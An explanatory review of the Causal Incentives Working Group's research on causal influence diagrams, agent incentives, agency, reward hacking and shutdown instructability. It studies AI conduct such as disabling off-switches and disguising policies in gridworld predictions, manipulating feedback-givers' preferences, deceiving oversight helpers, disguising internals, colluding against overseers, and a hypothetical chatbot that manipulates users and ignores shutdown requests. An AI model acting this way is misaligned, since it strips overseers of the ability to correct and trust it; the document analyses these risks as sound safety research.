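# "Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI": what the Causal Incentives Working Group's research programme achieved and left open

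## Causal influence diagrams and the theory of incentives, 2019 to 2022

"Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI" is a sequence of five posts that Tom Everitt and colleagues published between 12 June and 21 July 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The posts summarise several years of research that uses causal diagrams to define precisely what an AI agent stands to gain from knowing or influencing, and they list open questions. Most of the theory of incentives they build on dates from 2019 to 2022.

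Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), founded the Causal Incentives Working Group with Ryan Carey of Oxford. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), Carey recalls their conversations in 2019 about whether the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models might be useful for AI safety. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, June 2021) describes theworry that prompted the work, which was that training may reward an agent for avoiding correction, manipulating its users or interfering with its own learning, in ways its designers may never notice. For example, a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks could raise its score by making people's opinions more extreme and so easier to predict, though nobody asked it to. The group thought it could identify such incentives from the structure of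 the task, without looking inside the system. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals.

### Mr Jones's lawn

The sequence's running example is Mr Jones, who must decide whether to water his lawn. In a causal graph, each variable is a node, an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop. In Mr Jones's graph, the weather affects both the forecast and how green the grass is, and the sprinkler also affects the grass. Before deciding, he can see the forecast and whether the newspaper has come.

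A causal graph, unlike a table of correlations, predicts the results of interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside. Carey gives the example of a sprinkler that is on half the time, where the health of the grass matches the sprinkler's state 90% of the time. If you see healthy grass, the chance that the sprinkler is on is 90%. If you lay healthy turf yourself, the chance is 50%, because the state of the grass does not affect the sprinkler. If you turn the sprinkler on, the grass will be healthy 90% of the time. The correlations alone are consistent with an arrow in either direction, so you need to know the arrow's actual direction to predict which of the two interventions will change the other variable.

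Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case had one thing been different, and a model that only predicts the effects of interventions can't answer them. Carey describes two models of the lawn that make the same predictions about every intervention. In the first, a minority of the grass thrives only if it stays dry. In the second, some of the grass thrives whatever happens and some never does. If the grass is healthy, the probability that it would be healthy with the sprinkler on is 90% in the first model and 100% in the second. Calculating this probability requires what Pearl calls a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a random background term. You keep the background terms as they were, change one variable and recompute the rest. Two of the group's four incentive concepts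 depend on this procedure.

Influence runs only forwards along arrows, but information runs both ways: wet ground is evidence of rain. The d-separation criterion determines whether learning one variable can tell you anything about another, given what you have already observed. It looks at every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows:

- A middle node in a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) blocks the path once you have observed it. If Mr Jones has looked out of the window and seen the weather, the forecast can tell him nothing more about the grass.
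- A collider, where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), blocks the path *until* you observe it or one of its effects. The weather and a sprinkler on a timer have nothing to do with each other, but if the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained.

If every path has a block somewhere, the two variables are independent given the observations, whatever the probabilities happen to be.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that includes decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, and utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, which represent what the agent is optimising. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. The diagram leaves open the agent's policy, which maps observations to choices, and the theory assumes a policy that maximises expected utility. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*,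 Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to model the situation in which a system will be trained and ask what an optimal policy would look like there.

### Four incentives and their tests

The first version of the theory, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), had only two concepts. An agent has an "observation incentive" for anything it would benefit from seeing and an "intervention incentive" for anything it would benefit from setting. A year later, Carey, Langlois and colleagues pointed out that these concepts overstate what shapes behaviour. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. They added two narrower concepts that take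 account of what the agent can do, and *Agent Incentives* brought all four together under the names still in use.

**Value of information** is how much the agent's best achievable expected utility rises if it can observe a variable before deciding. The test is to add an arrow from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already, and check whether the variable carries information about the utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The forecast passes because it connects to the grass through the weather, which Mr Jones has not seen. The newspaper fails because its paths to the grass are blocked. The path newspaper → sprinkler → grass is blocked at the sprinkler, which is the decision. The path newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← weather → grass is open at the sprinkler, an observed collider, but blocked at the forecast, which he has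 read. Theorists call the arrow from the newspaper to the decision "nonrequisite".

In an example with invented numbers, the probability of sun is 0.5 and the forecast is right 80% of the time. Mr Jones gets utility 1 if he waters in sun or leaves the sprinkler off in rain, and 0 otherwise. Without the forecast, his expected utility is 0.5 whatever he does. Following the forecast raises it to 0.8, so the forecast is worth 0.3. The newspaper is worth nothing. Seeing the weather itself would add another 0.2, bringing his expected utility to 1, and would make the forecast worthless.

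A **response incentive** exists on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on that variable would change the agent's decision. The agent does not revise its policy after the intervention. The test is to delete all nonrequisite arrows into the decision and check whether a directed path (one that follows the arrows) still leads from the variable to the decision. The forecast passes, and so does the weather, which affects the decision through the forecast. The newspaper fails, as does the groundwater level, which has no directed path to the decision even before the deletion.

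A response incentive is desirable on a shutdown button but not on an applicant's race. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, school affects education, and education affects grades, while gender in this hypothetical affects none of these. An accurate predictor will ignore gender and use the school, so it has a response incentive on race even though race is not an input. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an incentive exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing a person's race would change the prediction. Removing the school from the inputs removes the response incentive but gives race positive value of information, so a predictor that later had access to race, or to some unanticipated correlate, would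 use it. Either a response incentive or positive value of information can occur without the other, so a designer needs to check for both.

A variable has **value of control** if the agent could do better by also choosing how that variable is produced. The test is whether a directed path leads from the variable to utility after the nonrequisite arrows are deleted. Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather. He would also gain from controlling the forecast, because he could make it accurate (worth 0.2 in the numbers above). He would gain nothing from controlling the newspaper.

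**An instrumental control incentive** narrows this to variables the agent can influence. A variable meets the test if it lies on a directed path from the decision to utility, or at the end of one. The grass qualifies, but the weather does not because sprinklers don't change it.

The definition behind that simple test is the hardest of the four. In the sequence's fourth post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues imagine two copies of the decision, one that acts on the world only through the variable X and one that acts through every other route. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the incentive exists. Giving the agent full control of X instead would only measure value of control again. In symbols, X_d is the value X would have taken had the decision been d, and U(X_d) is the utility that follows if X takes that value while the agent's actual decision stands. The incentive exists if, under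 every optimal policy and in some situation the agent can find itself in, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from that of U for some d.

In the click-maximising recommender, the posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the system instead for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. No path then runs from the posts through the changed opinions to the reward. The group later generalised this approach as path-specific objectives, which give an agent no credit for effects that run through a chosen variable.

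### What the tests settle

Everitt and colleagues proved in *Agent Incentives* that all four tests are sound and complete. Sound means that if a test rules an incentive out, no decision problem with that graph has the incentive, whatever its probabilities and utilities. Complete means that if a test does not rule an incentive out, some choice of probabilities and utilities produces it, so the graph alone is not enough to rule it out.

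The proof of completeness for instrumental control shows how modest that second guarantee is, because it relies on a model built to contain the incentive. For any graph with a path from the decision through X to utility, the proof uses a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else is zero. Utility then equals the decision, so the agent picks 1. If X had instead taken the value it would have had under a choice of 0, utility would have dropped to 0, so the agent has an incentive to control X. Completeness is harder to prove for value of information, because a variable can be correlated with utility without being useful for choosing. Nielsen and Jensen tried to prove it in 1999 but overlooked this gap. Two other groups found correct proofs independently at about the same time as the working group.

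Mr Jones's lawn shows the gap if we keep the same graph and a forecast that is right 80% of the time, but let the sun shine nine days in ten. Even after a forecast of rain, the chance of sun is about 69%, so he should water regardless and the forecast is useless to him. Yet the forecast still passes the test. Passing therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its results cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The tests are therefore more informative for safety when they rule out an incentive, which they do reliably if the graph is right. When they flag one, that is only a reason to look closer.

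The proviso about the graph matters too. Somebody has to know the causal relationships, and the diagrams cope badly with relationships that change over time. The group's answer is that designers often know the relevant arrows because they built the agent and chose its objective. That is more convincing for the reward function than for the inside of a user's head. The fourth post goes further and argues that most incentives are impossible to infer without a causal model, citing a 2019 result by Miller and colleagues. Yet the same post lists extending that result to other kinds of incentive as future work, so "most" was running ahead of the proofs. (A later theorem about whether agents themselves need causal models is a separate matter.)

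There is some evidence, from toy environments, that the diagrams can predict how real algorithms behave before anyone runs them. Langlois and Everitt studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, in settings where a person may interrupt the agent or override its actions. They drew a diagram for each algorithm showing which causal effects its learning rule takes into account. Q-learning updates its estimates as though its next action will be the best one available, so it ignores the possibility of an override. Black-box methods such as evolutionary search take every effect into account. A variant of another algorithm, SARSA, ignores the override's effect on its current action but counts the effect on later ones. Langlois and Everitt therefore predicted that black-box methods would both disable an off-switch and disguise their policies, that the SARSA variant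 would only disable the switch, and that Q-learning would do neither. Everitt and colleagues report in their 2021 progress post that experiments in gridworlds (small simulated mazes) matched these predictions.

### Influence without an incentive

In early 2021 the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman objected to the recommender fix, arguing that an agent with no incentive to control a variable may still affect it. Their example is a mobile game in which an AI picks opponents for new players and profits when they buy expensive weapons. Losing to someone with a flashy mace makes a newcomer overrate maces. Suppose the designers tell the AI to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of weapons had never changed. Watching the mace in action also teaches the player how to use one, so ranking and skill move together in all the AI's data. A model that attributes the purchases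 to skill can fit that data perfectly. Using that model, the AI will still predict that showing off the mace sells maces, and will match players as it would have under the original objective.

The authors agreed that the absence of a control incentive does not protect a variable from side effects. They renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to stress that the concept covers only control as a means to utility. The new name is more accurate, but it answers only half of the objection. Armstrong replied that the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose, which is worse than an incidental side effect, and Everitt conceded that there might be subtleties there.

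Carey's thesis adds a fifth concept, the impact incentive. A variable has an impact incentive when every optimal policy moves it more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would leave it, whether or not the change serves the agent's goal. For example, a recommender might show persuasive videos because users already like clicking on them, and shift users' opinions as a side effect. The graphical test requires only that the variable and some utility both lie downstream of the decision. It is sound and complete like the others, but it rules out very little, because in any task where the decision can affect utility, it flags everything the decision can affect. It still flags users' opinions in the repaired recommender, since posts still change them. Carey also notes that path-specific objectives work only if the protected variable is robust to unintentional influence, and that when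 this holds remains an open question. Armstrong and Gorman worked on roughly this question.

### More than one learner

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different problem in 2021. He noted that the formalism misses incentives arising between two learning systems that adapt to each other. Everitt expected multi-agent diagrams to cover these incentives.

Two years later, the fourth post still lists actor-critic training, a standard case, as falling outside the single-agent test. In this kind of training, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, while the critic's utility comes from predicting the real reward. The action affects the state of the world and the state affects the reward, but the actor's own diagram has no path from the action through the state to the score, so the test finds no instrumental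 control incentive on the state. In practice, the actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned to score actions by the reward they lead to.

Carey gives a related case with only one learner. If a diagram treats a Q-learning system as a single agent that maximises reward, there is an instrumental control incentive on the future state. If it treats only the component that picks the action with the highest estimated value as the agent, the incentive disappears, even though the physical system is the same. An absence of incentive may therefore reflect where someone drew the boundary of the agent, which is troubling for a method whose findings of no incentive are supposed to be the reliable ones.

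Everitt and colleagues explain in the fourth post that the single-decision tests can be applied to each agent in turn by treating every other decision as if it followed a fixed policy. But most of the incentive concepts compare the world with a hypothetical one in which the agent sees or controls more, and the other agents might react to that difference. For example, an adversary who knows you are better informed may play more cautiously. With several agents, extra information can even lower your expected utility, which never happens to a lone optimiser, who can always ignore it. The group found that the single-decision tests remain valid if nothing else adapts to the change in question. They stated this condition with mechanised causal graphs, which add a node for the rule behind each variable. In actor-critic training the critic adapts, so the condition does not hold.

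Van Merwijk and colleagues (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the first complete test for value of information in soluble diagrams where a single agent makes several decisions. "Soluble" means that the agent may forget things between decisions as long as they no longer matter to choosing well. They left the other incentive concepts, and multi-agent diagrams, to future work. Carey's thesis begins to address insoluble diagrams, such as one where two decisions affect the same utility and each is made without observing the other. It shows that in some insoluble diagrams, an observation that existing tests cannot rule out may indeed be needed for an optimal decision, but it does not provide a complete test.

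The group has built a language in which such tests could be stated for several agents. In one game from its 2021 work on multi-agent influence diagrams, a store that knows its stock sets a price, and a customer who knows how much they want the product decides whether to buy. The diagram shows that one can solve the customer's decision separately for any given price. A customer who badly wants the product will buy even at full price, so a threat to buy only at a discount is not credible. The game tree that economists normally draw does not show this, because the customer's choice cannot be split off as a game of its own. Hammond and colleagues then added interventions and counterfactuals to these diagrams in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), and called the result causal games. They described existing incentive analysis as limited to one agent and one decision, and hoped that causal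 games would provide the basis for extending it.

Two Oxford theses from 2024 show how much of that hope had been realised by then. Fox's *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (2024) develops causal games at length, with results on equilibria, forgetful agents, computational complexity and what an intervention means when players may or may not know about it in advance. Carey's thesis outlines how the incentive concepts might extend to several decisions. Neither thesis lists a graphical test for the incentives of several interacting agents among its main results.

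## The five posts of 2023 and where they stopped

The sequence opened on 12 June 2023 with an introduction by Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, who hoped to build a theory of agency on causal foundations. They use "agent" to mean a system that acts as if it is trying to steer the world in a particular direction, which includes animals, people and organisations as well as some AI systems. They regard AI agents with the wrong goals as a distinct kind of danger because such agents may resist correction, whereas an asteroid heading for Earth would not resist being deflected.

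They wanted the theory to explain how agency arises and how people can lose it, how to recognise and measure it, and how an agent will behave in new situations. Designers could then avoid especially risky configurations, and regulators would know better which warning signs to watch for and how much evidence of safety to demand. The second post, on 20 June, introduced causal models, and the third, on 30 June, gave the account of agency.

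### Agency as adaptation

The third post, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, starts with Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because water makes the grass green. If somebody replaced the grass with a variety that needs less water, he would water less. He acts as he does because of the consequences, and the post treats this as the most important mark of an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind much of the post, contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not grow if the pipe were wider.

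An ordinary causal graph cannot show this dependence, because an arrow from the grass back to the sprinkler would create a loop. A mechanised causal graph can show it, because it adds a node for the rule, or mechanism, behind each variable. The sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's mechanism is the way grass responds to water. An arrow from the grass mechanism to the watering policy means that Mr Jones will change his policy if the type of grass changes and he has a chance to find out. His policy will not change if someone paints the grass green one afternoon.

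*Discovering Agents* turns this idea into a test. In its main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.70 if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and runs enough trials for the mouse to notice, the mouse will switch to left. It will also switch if the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

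The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse values only the cheese for its own sake. You can test this by cutting a variable off from its effects and checking whether the policy still responds. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut and the response remains, which makes it a utility node. The left-or-right choice is a decision node because the mouse's policy responds to the cheese only as long as the choice has effects.

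Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent plays optimally after every change to the mechanisms. They also gave examples where it fails. For instance, if a person and a robot have the same utility, it attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

The test gives a yes-or-no answer, but MacDermott and colleagues argue that agency comes in degrees. They list eight dimensions, including how many options a system has, how much it influences, how quickly and robustly it adapts, and how coherently it pursues a goal. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, pursues its goal more coherently than humans do but has far fewer options. They do not explain how to combine the dimensions into one measure.

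### Thermostats and reflexes

When *Discovering Agents* appeared on the Alignment Forum in August 2022, a commenter objected that its test works only on variables that somebody has already sorted into mechanisms and ordinary variables. Nothing in a physical system is labelled as a policy. The commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as one, and whether an ant that joins a fight acts on some representation of saving its queen. They thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it.

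In the discussion under *Discovering Agents*, Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on such a division, but said that a repeated game provides a natural one. Whatever happens within a round is an ordinary variable, and whatever carries over between rounds and shapes them is a mechanism. This works for a mouse in a maze but, as another commenter pointed out, it works less well for an agent that can rethink its policy halfway through a round. Capable AI systems are likely to be able to do this.

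Everitt replied that people would have evolved other reflexes in another kind of world, so he traced the spinal reflex to an "agentic decision by evolution". A thermostat likewise inherits its agency from its designers. The paper makes the same argument. If you rewire a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will not adapt, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the finished policy usually does not.

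This reply is consistent, but it makes agency depend heavily on where you draw the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar dependence on the choice of variables. In a model with a blueprint, a thermometer and the correctness of its readings, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if you leave out the blueprint, or the utility if you leave out correctness instead. For safety, it matters more whether a deployed system will adapt by itself. Everitt said he wanted to think further about "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, but he had only half-developed thoughts on them.

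Others asked whether anyone could run the test in practice. Everitt guessed that the number of steps would grow with the square of the number of variables. That seems optimistic for the published algorithm, which may have to try every combination of the other variables' values for each pair of variables. With ten two-valued variables, that is up to 256 combinations per pair. He then said that the work's main value was conceptual clarification and that the existence of practical algorithms was "almost irrelevant". A reader pointed out that the paper repeatedly refers to experiments, empirical data and real systems. DeepMind's own summary, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), also offers "a precise experimental process".

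Everitt conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly. He said it matters that someone could run the experiment in principle, because that grounds the concept even if nobody runs it. This is a reasonable defence of a definition, but it means the work gave regulators a clearer question to ask about a system without a tool for answering it.

### The incentive to manipulate feedback

Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers intended. In the fifth post, *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider systems that learn from human feedback. People sometimes reward the wrong thing by mistake, such as a credible-sounding summary that misses the key points. More worryingly, the system may change the people who give the feedback. Users normally read a post before deciding whether to "like" it, so their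 preferences lie on a causal path from the system's behaviour to its reward. As with the click-maximising recommender, the system can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on those preferences.

Ward and colleagues apply the same test to three proposed remedies and find that the incentive survives each one:

- **Scalable oversight** gives the human a helper system that points out errors and warns of manipulation. The path through the human's preferences remains, and the learning system now has an incentive to deceive the helper too. The two systems might also collude. A helper that chooses its whole policy at once, and not each act separately, may realise that it can shape the learner into cooperating with it against the human.
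- **Interpretability** tools let the human base feedback on the network's internal workings, so that a plan to deceive can be penalised before it succeeds. The system still gains by influencing the human, and it may also gain by disguising its internal workings.
- **Impact measures** penalise a system for moving the user's preferences away from where they would have been had it done nothing, or had it taken some safe default action. This gives the system a new reason to control the preferences, because it now benefits from stopping users developing new interests.

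The interpretability argument depends on the network's internals being something the system "decides", and the mechanised graph gives a reason to think they are. If people rewarded different behaviour, training would produce different internals, but behaviour would still follow from the internals in the same way. By the group's test, the decision is therefore located in the internals.

These findings are weaker than they may sound. The graphical test will flag every scheme in which a person sees a system's behaviour and then scores it, because every such scheme has a path through that person. The test cannot measure how much a good helper reduces the gains from manipulation, and Ward and colleagues accept that a helper may make manipulation harder.

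### Path-specific objectives

A path-specific objective is the remedy that does remove the incentive. In an example with invented numbers, a recommender can show either a calm post, which gets a click with probability 0.5, or an inflammatory one. The inflammatory post would get a click with probability 0.4 if the user's mood stayed the same, but it makes the user angry, which raises the probability to 0.7. Under an ordinary objective, the recommender compares 0.7 with 0.5 and picks the inflammatory post. A path-specific objective scores each post as if the user's mood were what it would have been under a default action, here showing the calm post. The recommender then compares 0.4 with 0.5 and picks the calm post.

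If a is the action under consideration, d is the default, and M_a and M_d are the user's moods that would follow each, the agent maximises the expected value of U(a, M_d) instead of U(a, M_a). It gets neither credit nor a penalty for changing the user's mood, whereas an impact measure would penalise the change.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed the method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) for what they call delicate parts of the world, where the outcome we want is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. In their simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the path-specific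 agent takes the short path and has no reason to rescue them.

One drawback is that the designer needs a causal model of the user. The score depends on a situation that never occurs, in which the user sees the inflammatory post but is in the mood the calm one would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify such effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulator than with real people. They suggest approximations, such as simulating how preferences would change under a trusted policy or keeping preferences fixed at their starting values.

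How the designer obtains the model also matters. Kenton and colleagues, working within the group, re-examined its earlier fix for recommenders, which rewards clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. If the predictor learned from past click data, a change in how posts affect people would change its predictions and hence the recommender's policy. The recommender would then adapt to its own influence on users, though the original diagram shows no such incentive. They concluded that the graphical tests are trustworthy only when no mechanism other than an agent's policy responds to other mechanisms, which is a serious qualification.

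The other drawback is that the recommender can still influence users without an incentive to do so. If the inflammatory post would get a click with probability 0.55 even from a calm user, the recommender now picks it under the path-specific objective too, and the user still ends up angry. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where seeing a topic made users more interested in it. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully harming accuracy, but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not prevent echo chambers.

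They justify it by defining manipulation as influence that is intentional and covert, so an agent that doesn't intend to influence preferences cannot be manipulative. A commenter doubted that "covert" could be defined objectively, since anything might appeal to the biases of the wrong person. An author replied that a recommender could use covert means without aiming to, because nobody has trained it to avoid them and they may be the easiest route to reward.

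The commenter then proposed defining manipulation as influence that breaks through a person's boundary, as something might pierce a bacterium's membrane instead of entering through its channels. The author thought this might work but saw no easy way to define a boundary that stops covert messages and lets ordinary ones through, since both arrive through the eyes and ears. They came closest to agreeing that manipulation bypasses a person's rational deliberation, but neither formalised this idea. The method does not need a definition of "covert", because it removes the incentive for every kind of influence on preferences, but measuring whether it has reduced manipulation will require one.

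### The missing posts

On the contents page of *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, the Causal Incentives Working Group promises an account of agency, incentives, misspecification, generalisation, fairness and corrigibility. It never devoted a post to any of the last three, although the fourth post touches on fairness in hiring. In the fifth post, published on 21 July 2023, the group says the next will cover misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues the wrong goal even though its rewards were correct. When a reader later remarked that there was no next post, Everitt replied in September 2024 that it had got stuck "on the backburner" and that its content would largely come from a paper showing that robust agents learn causal models.

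The group did not lack material. The outline of the Causal Incentives Working Group's *UAI 2023 tutorial*, for a conference on uncertainty in AI, includes sessions on fairness, human control and generalisation. On corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to accept correction without manipulating the people who give it, a paper was already out. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can influence whether the user asks it to shut down, and it can ignore the request. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

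- **Obedience:** if the user requests shutdown, the agent is certain to shut down, along with any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the agent makes sure that the user requests shutdown whenever, given what the user knows, letting it continue would be worse in expectation than shutting it down.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would leave the user with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome. This excludes an agent that makes itself indispensable so that nobody dares to switch it off.

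Carey and Everitt proved that such an agent never leaves the user with negative expected utility. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant user asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. The user therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down, which caution ensures would give an expected utility of at least zero.

A second theorem shows that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when the user would still do at least as well as under shutdown if their values and behaviour changed in any way that left their vigilance intact. An agent that only infers what the user wants does not guarantee this. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and disobeys instructions, but correctly infers whether shutting down would benefit the user. It serves the user well until the user comes to value obedience for its own sake.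 The user's expected utility then falls to −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

None of the three existing methods that Carey and Everitt examined guarantees shutdown instructability without strong assumptions. One of them, utility indifference, adjusts the agent's utility to make it indifferent to being shut down, but the agent may still build other agents that refuse to stop. Carey and Everitt propose instead that the agent maximise its task reward subject to the three conditions. This works by definition if some policy meets them, but two of the conditions refer to the user's true utility function, and they acknowledge that anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximise it. They also note that ensuring vigilance with certainty is a strict requirement. The paper therefore defines precise conditions and establishes what meeting them guarantees, but leaves open how designers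 can meet them.

### Questions the posts left open

The posts end with lists of further work. The main questions are these:

- **Measuring agency.** MacDermott and colleagues ask how to measure goal-directedness in language models and in people, and whether a few independent dimensions underlie all the others. They also ask whether designers can build systems that are only partly goal-directed, like a satnav, which shows no drive to preserve itself. In the fourth post, Everitt and colleagues add the question of how to quantify an agent's degree of influence.
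- **Proxies.** When will a system use one variable as a stand-in for another, such as an applicant's degree subject for their gender? Value of information and response incentives give clues but no full answer.
- **Appropriate responses.** The graphical tests show whether an agent may have an incentive to respond to an instruction, but not whether it will respond in the right way.
- **Many decisions and many agents.** The incentive concepts still needed general definitions and graphical tests for these settings.
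- **Path-specific objectives in practice.** Ward and colleagues call for versions that cover several time steps and for trials in less toy-like environments. Both depend on inferring accurate causal models of users and on finding a measure of manipulation, which may involve asking people what preferences they would like to have.
- **What agents believe and how they choose.** Intent to deceive depends on the agent's own causal model of the world, which researchers might infer by combining behavioural experiments with interpretability. Ward and colleagues also ask which decision theories training instils, since some could make it easier for AI systems to collude against their overseers.

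## Do capable agents need a causal model of the world? Results from 2024 to 2026

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), the paper behind the sequence's missing post, addresses whether an agent has to learn about cause and effect to cope with new conditions. Judea Pearl had argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning, but systems with no explicit causal model were already adapting to a wide range of tasks. Researchers knew that an accurate causal model is enough for adapting well. Richens and Everitt proved that, under certain assumptions, it is also necessary. The paper received an honourable mention for outstanding paper at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

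### What the theorems assume and prove

Richens and Everitt treat a distributional shift as an intervention on the environment. They say an agent adapts to the shift if its regret stays small without retraining. They compare such an agent to a doctor who must make good decisions, without experimenting first, after moving to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment.

They represent such an agent by a **policy oracle**, which maps each shift σ to the policy π_σ the agent would follow after it. The oracle is δ-optimal if, for every shift σ in a given set, the expected utility of π_σ in the shifted environment is within δ of the maximum.

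The set contains all "local" interventions, which change a variable's value in a way that does not depend on any other variable, such as fixing the value, adding a constant to it or swapping 0 and 1. The set also contains random mixtures of these, and shifts that hide some of the agent's inputs. You can describe a local intervention without knowing the causal graph, so the proof does not assume knowledge of the graph it is meant to recover.

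The theorems make two assumptions about the task:

- **The decision does not affect the environment variables that determine utility.** This is the main restriction. Labelling a photograph does not change what is in it, so image classification qualifies. Most robotics and reinforcement learning does not, because the agent's actions change the state of the world.
- **The best policy depends on how the environment behaves.** Otherwise one policy would work everywhere, and an agent could adapt without knowing anything.

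The first theorem is that, for almost all such tasks, an optimal policy oracle determines the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all variables upstream of utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average. The second theorem allows some regret. Errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

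### Reading a probability off a switch

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent guesses a hidden variable X, which is 0 or 1, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. You want to know p, the probability that X is 1. You tell the agent that you will leave X alone with probability q and otherwise force it to 0. X is then 1 with probability qp, so guessing 1 earns qp on average and guessing 0 earns 1 − qp. The best guess switches from 0 to 1 when qp = 1/2, or q = 1/(2p). If you raise q from zero and the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. If it never switches, p is at most 1/2, and you can repeat the test by forcing X to 1 instead.

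An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate of p. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch anywhere between qp = 0.45 and qp = 0.55, so a switch at q = 0.625 shows only that p is between 0.72 and 0.88. Halving the permitted regret halves the width of that range.

The same method can find causal arrows. Suppose the agent guesses a different variable, Y, and you vary q, the probability that you leave Y alone instead of forcing it to 0. With X fixed at 1, the agent switches its guess at q = 0.625, so Y is naturally 1 with probability 0.8. With X fixed at 0, it switches at q = 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.6. Setting X changes the distribution of Y, so X must be a cause of Y. When you leave X alone, the agent switches at q = 0.714, which gives 0.7. That is halfway between 0.6 and 0.8, so X must be 1 half the time, even though the agent only guessed Y. The full proof repeats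 this step backwards along every path that leads to utility.

This limits what training can achieve. If a system's training data show only that two variables are correlated, they usually aren't enough to determine which causes which. When they aren't, no training method can guarantee low regret under shifts to both variables, however large the network.

Richens and Everitt also answer critics who thought causal definitions of harm, deception and incentives were impractical because causal models are hard to obtain. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a causal model, and that we can elicit it from the agent. But the theorem guarantees a full model only if the agent copes with every local shift to every relevant variable, including hidden ones. They expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to yield partial models. They tested the method only on small simulated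 tasks with two hidden variables, which are much simpler than extracting a recommender's model of its users.

### Dalcy's two objections

In December 2024 Dalcy, in *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, called the result a real advance but raised two objections. The first was that a policy oracle receives the shift as an input, whereas real agents have to find out what has changed through their senses, which are themselves part of the world.

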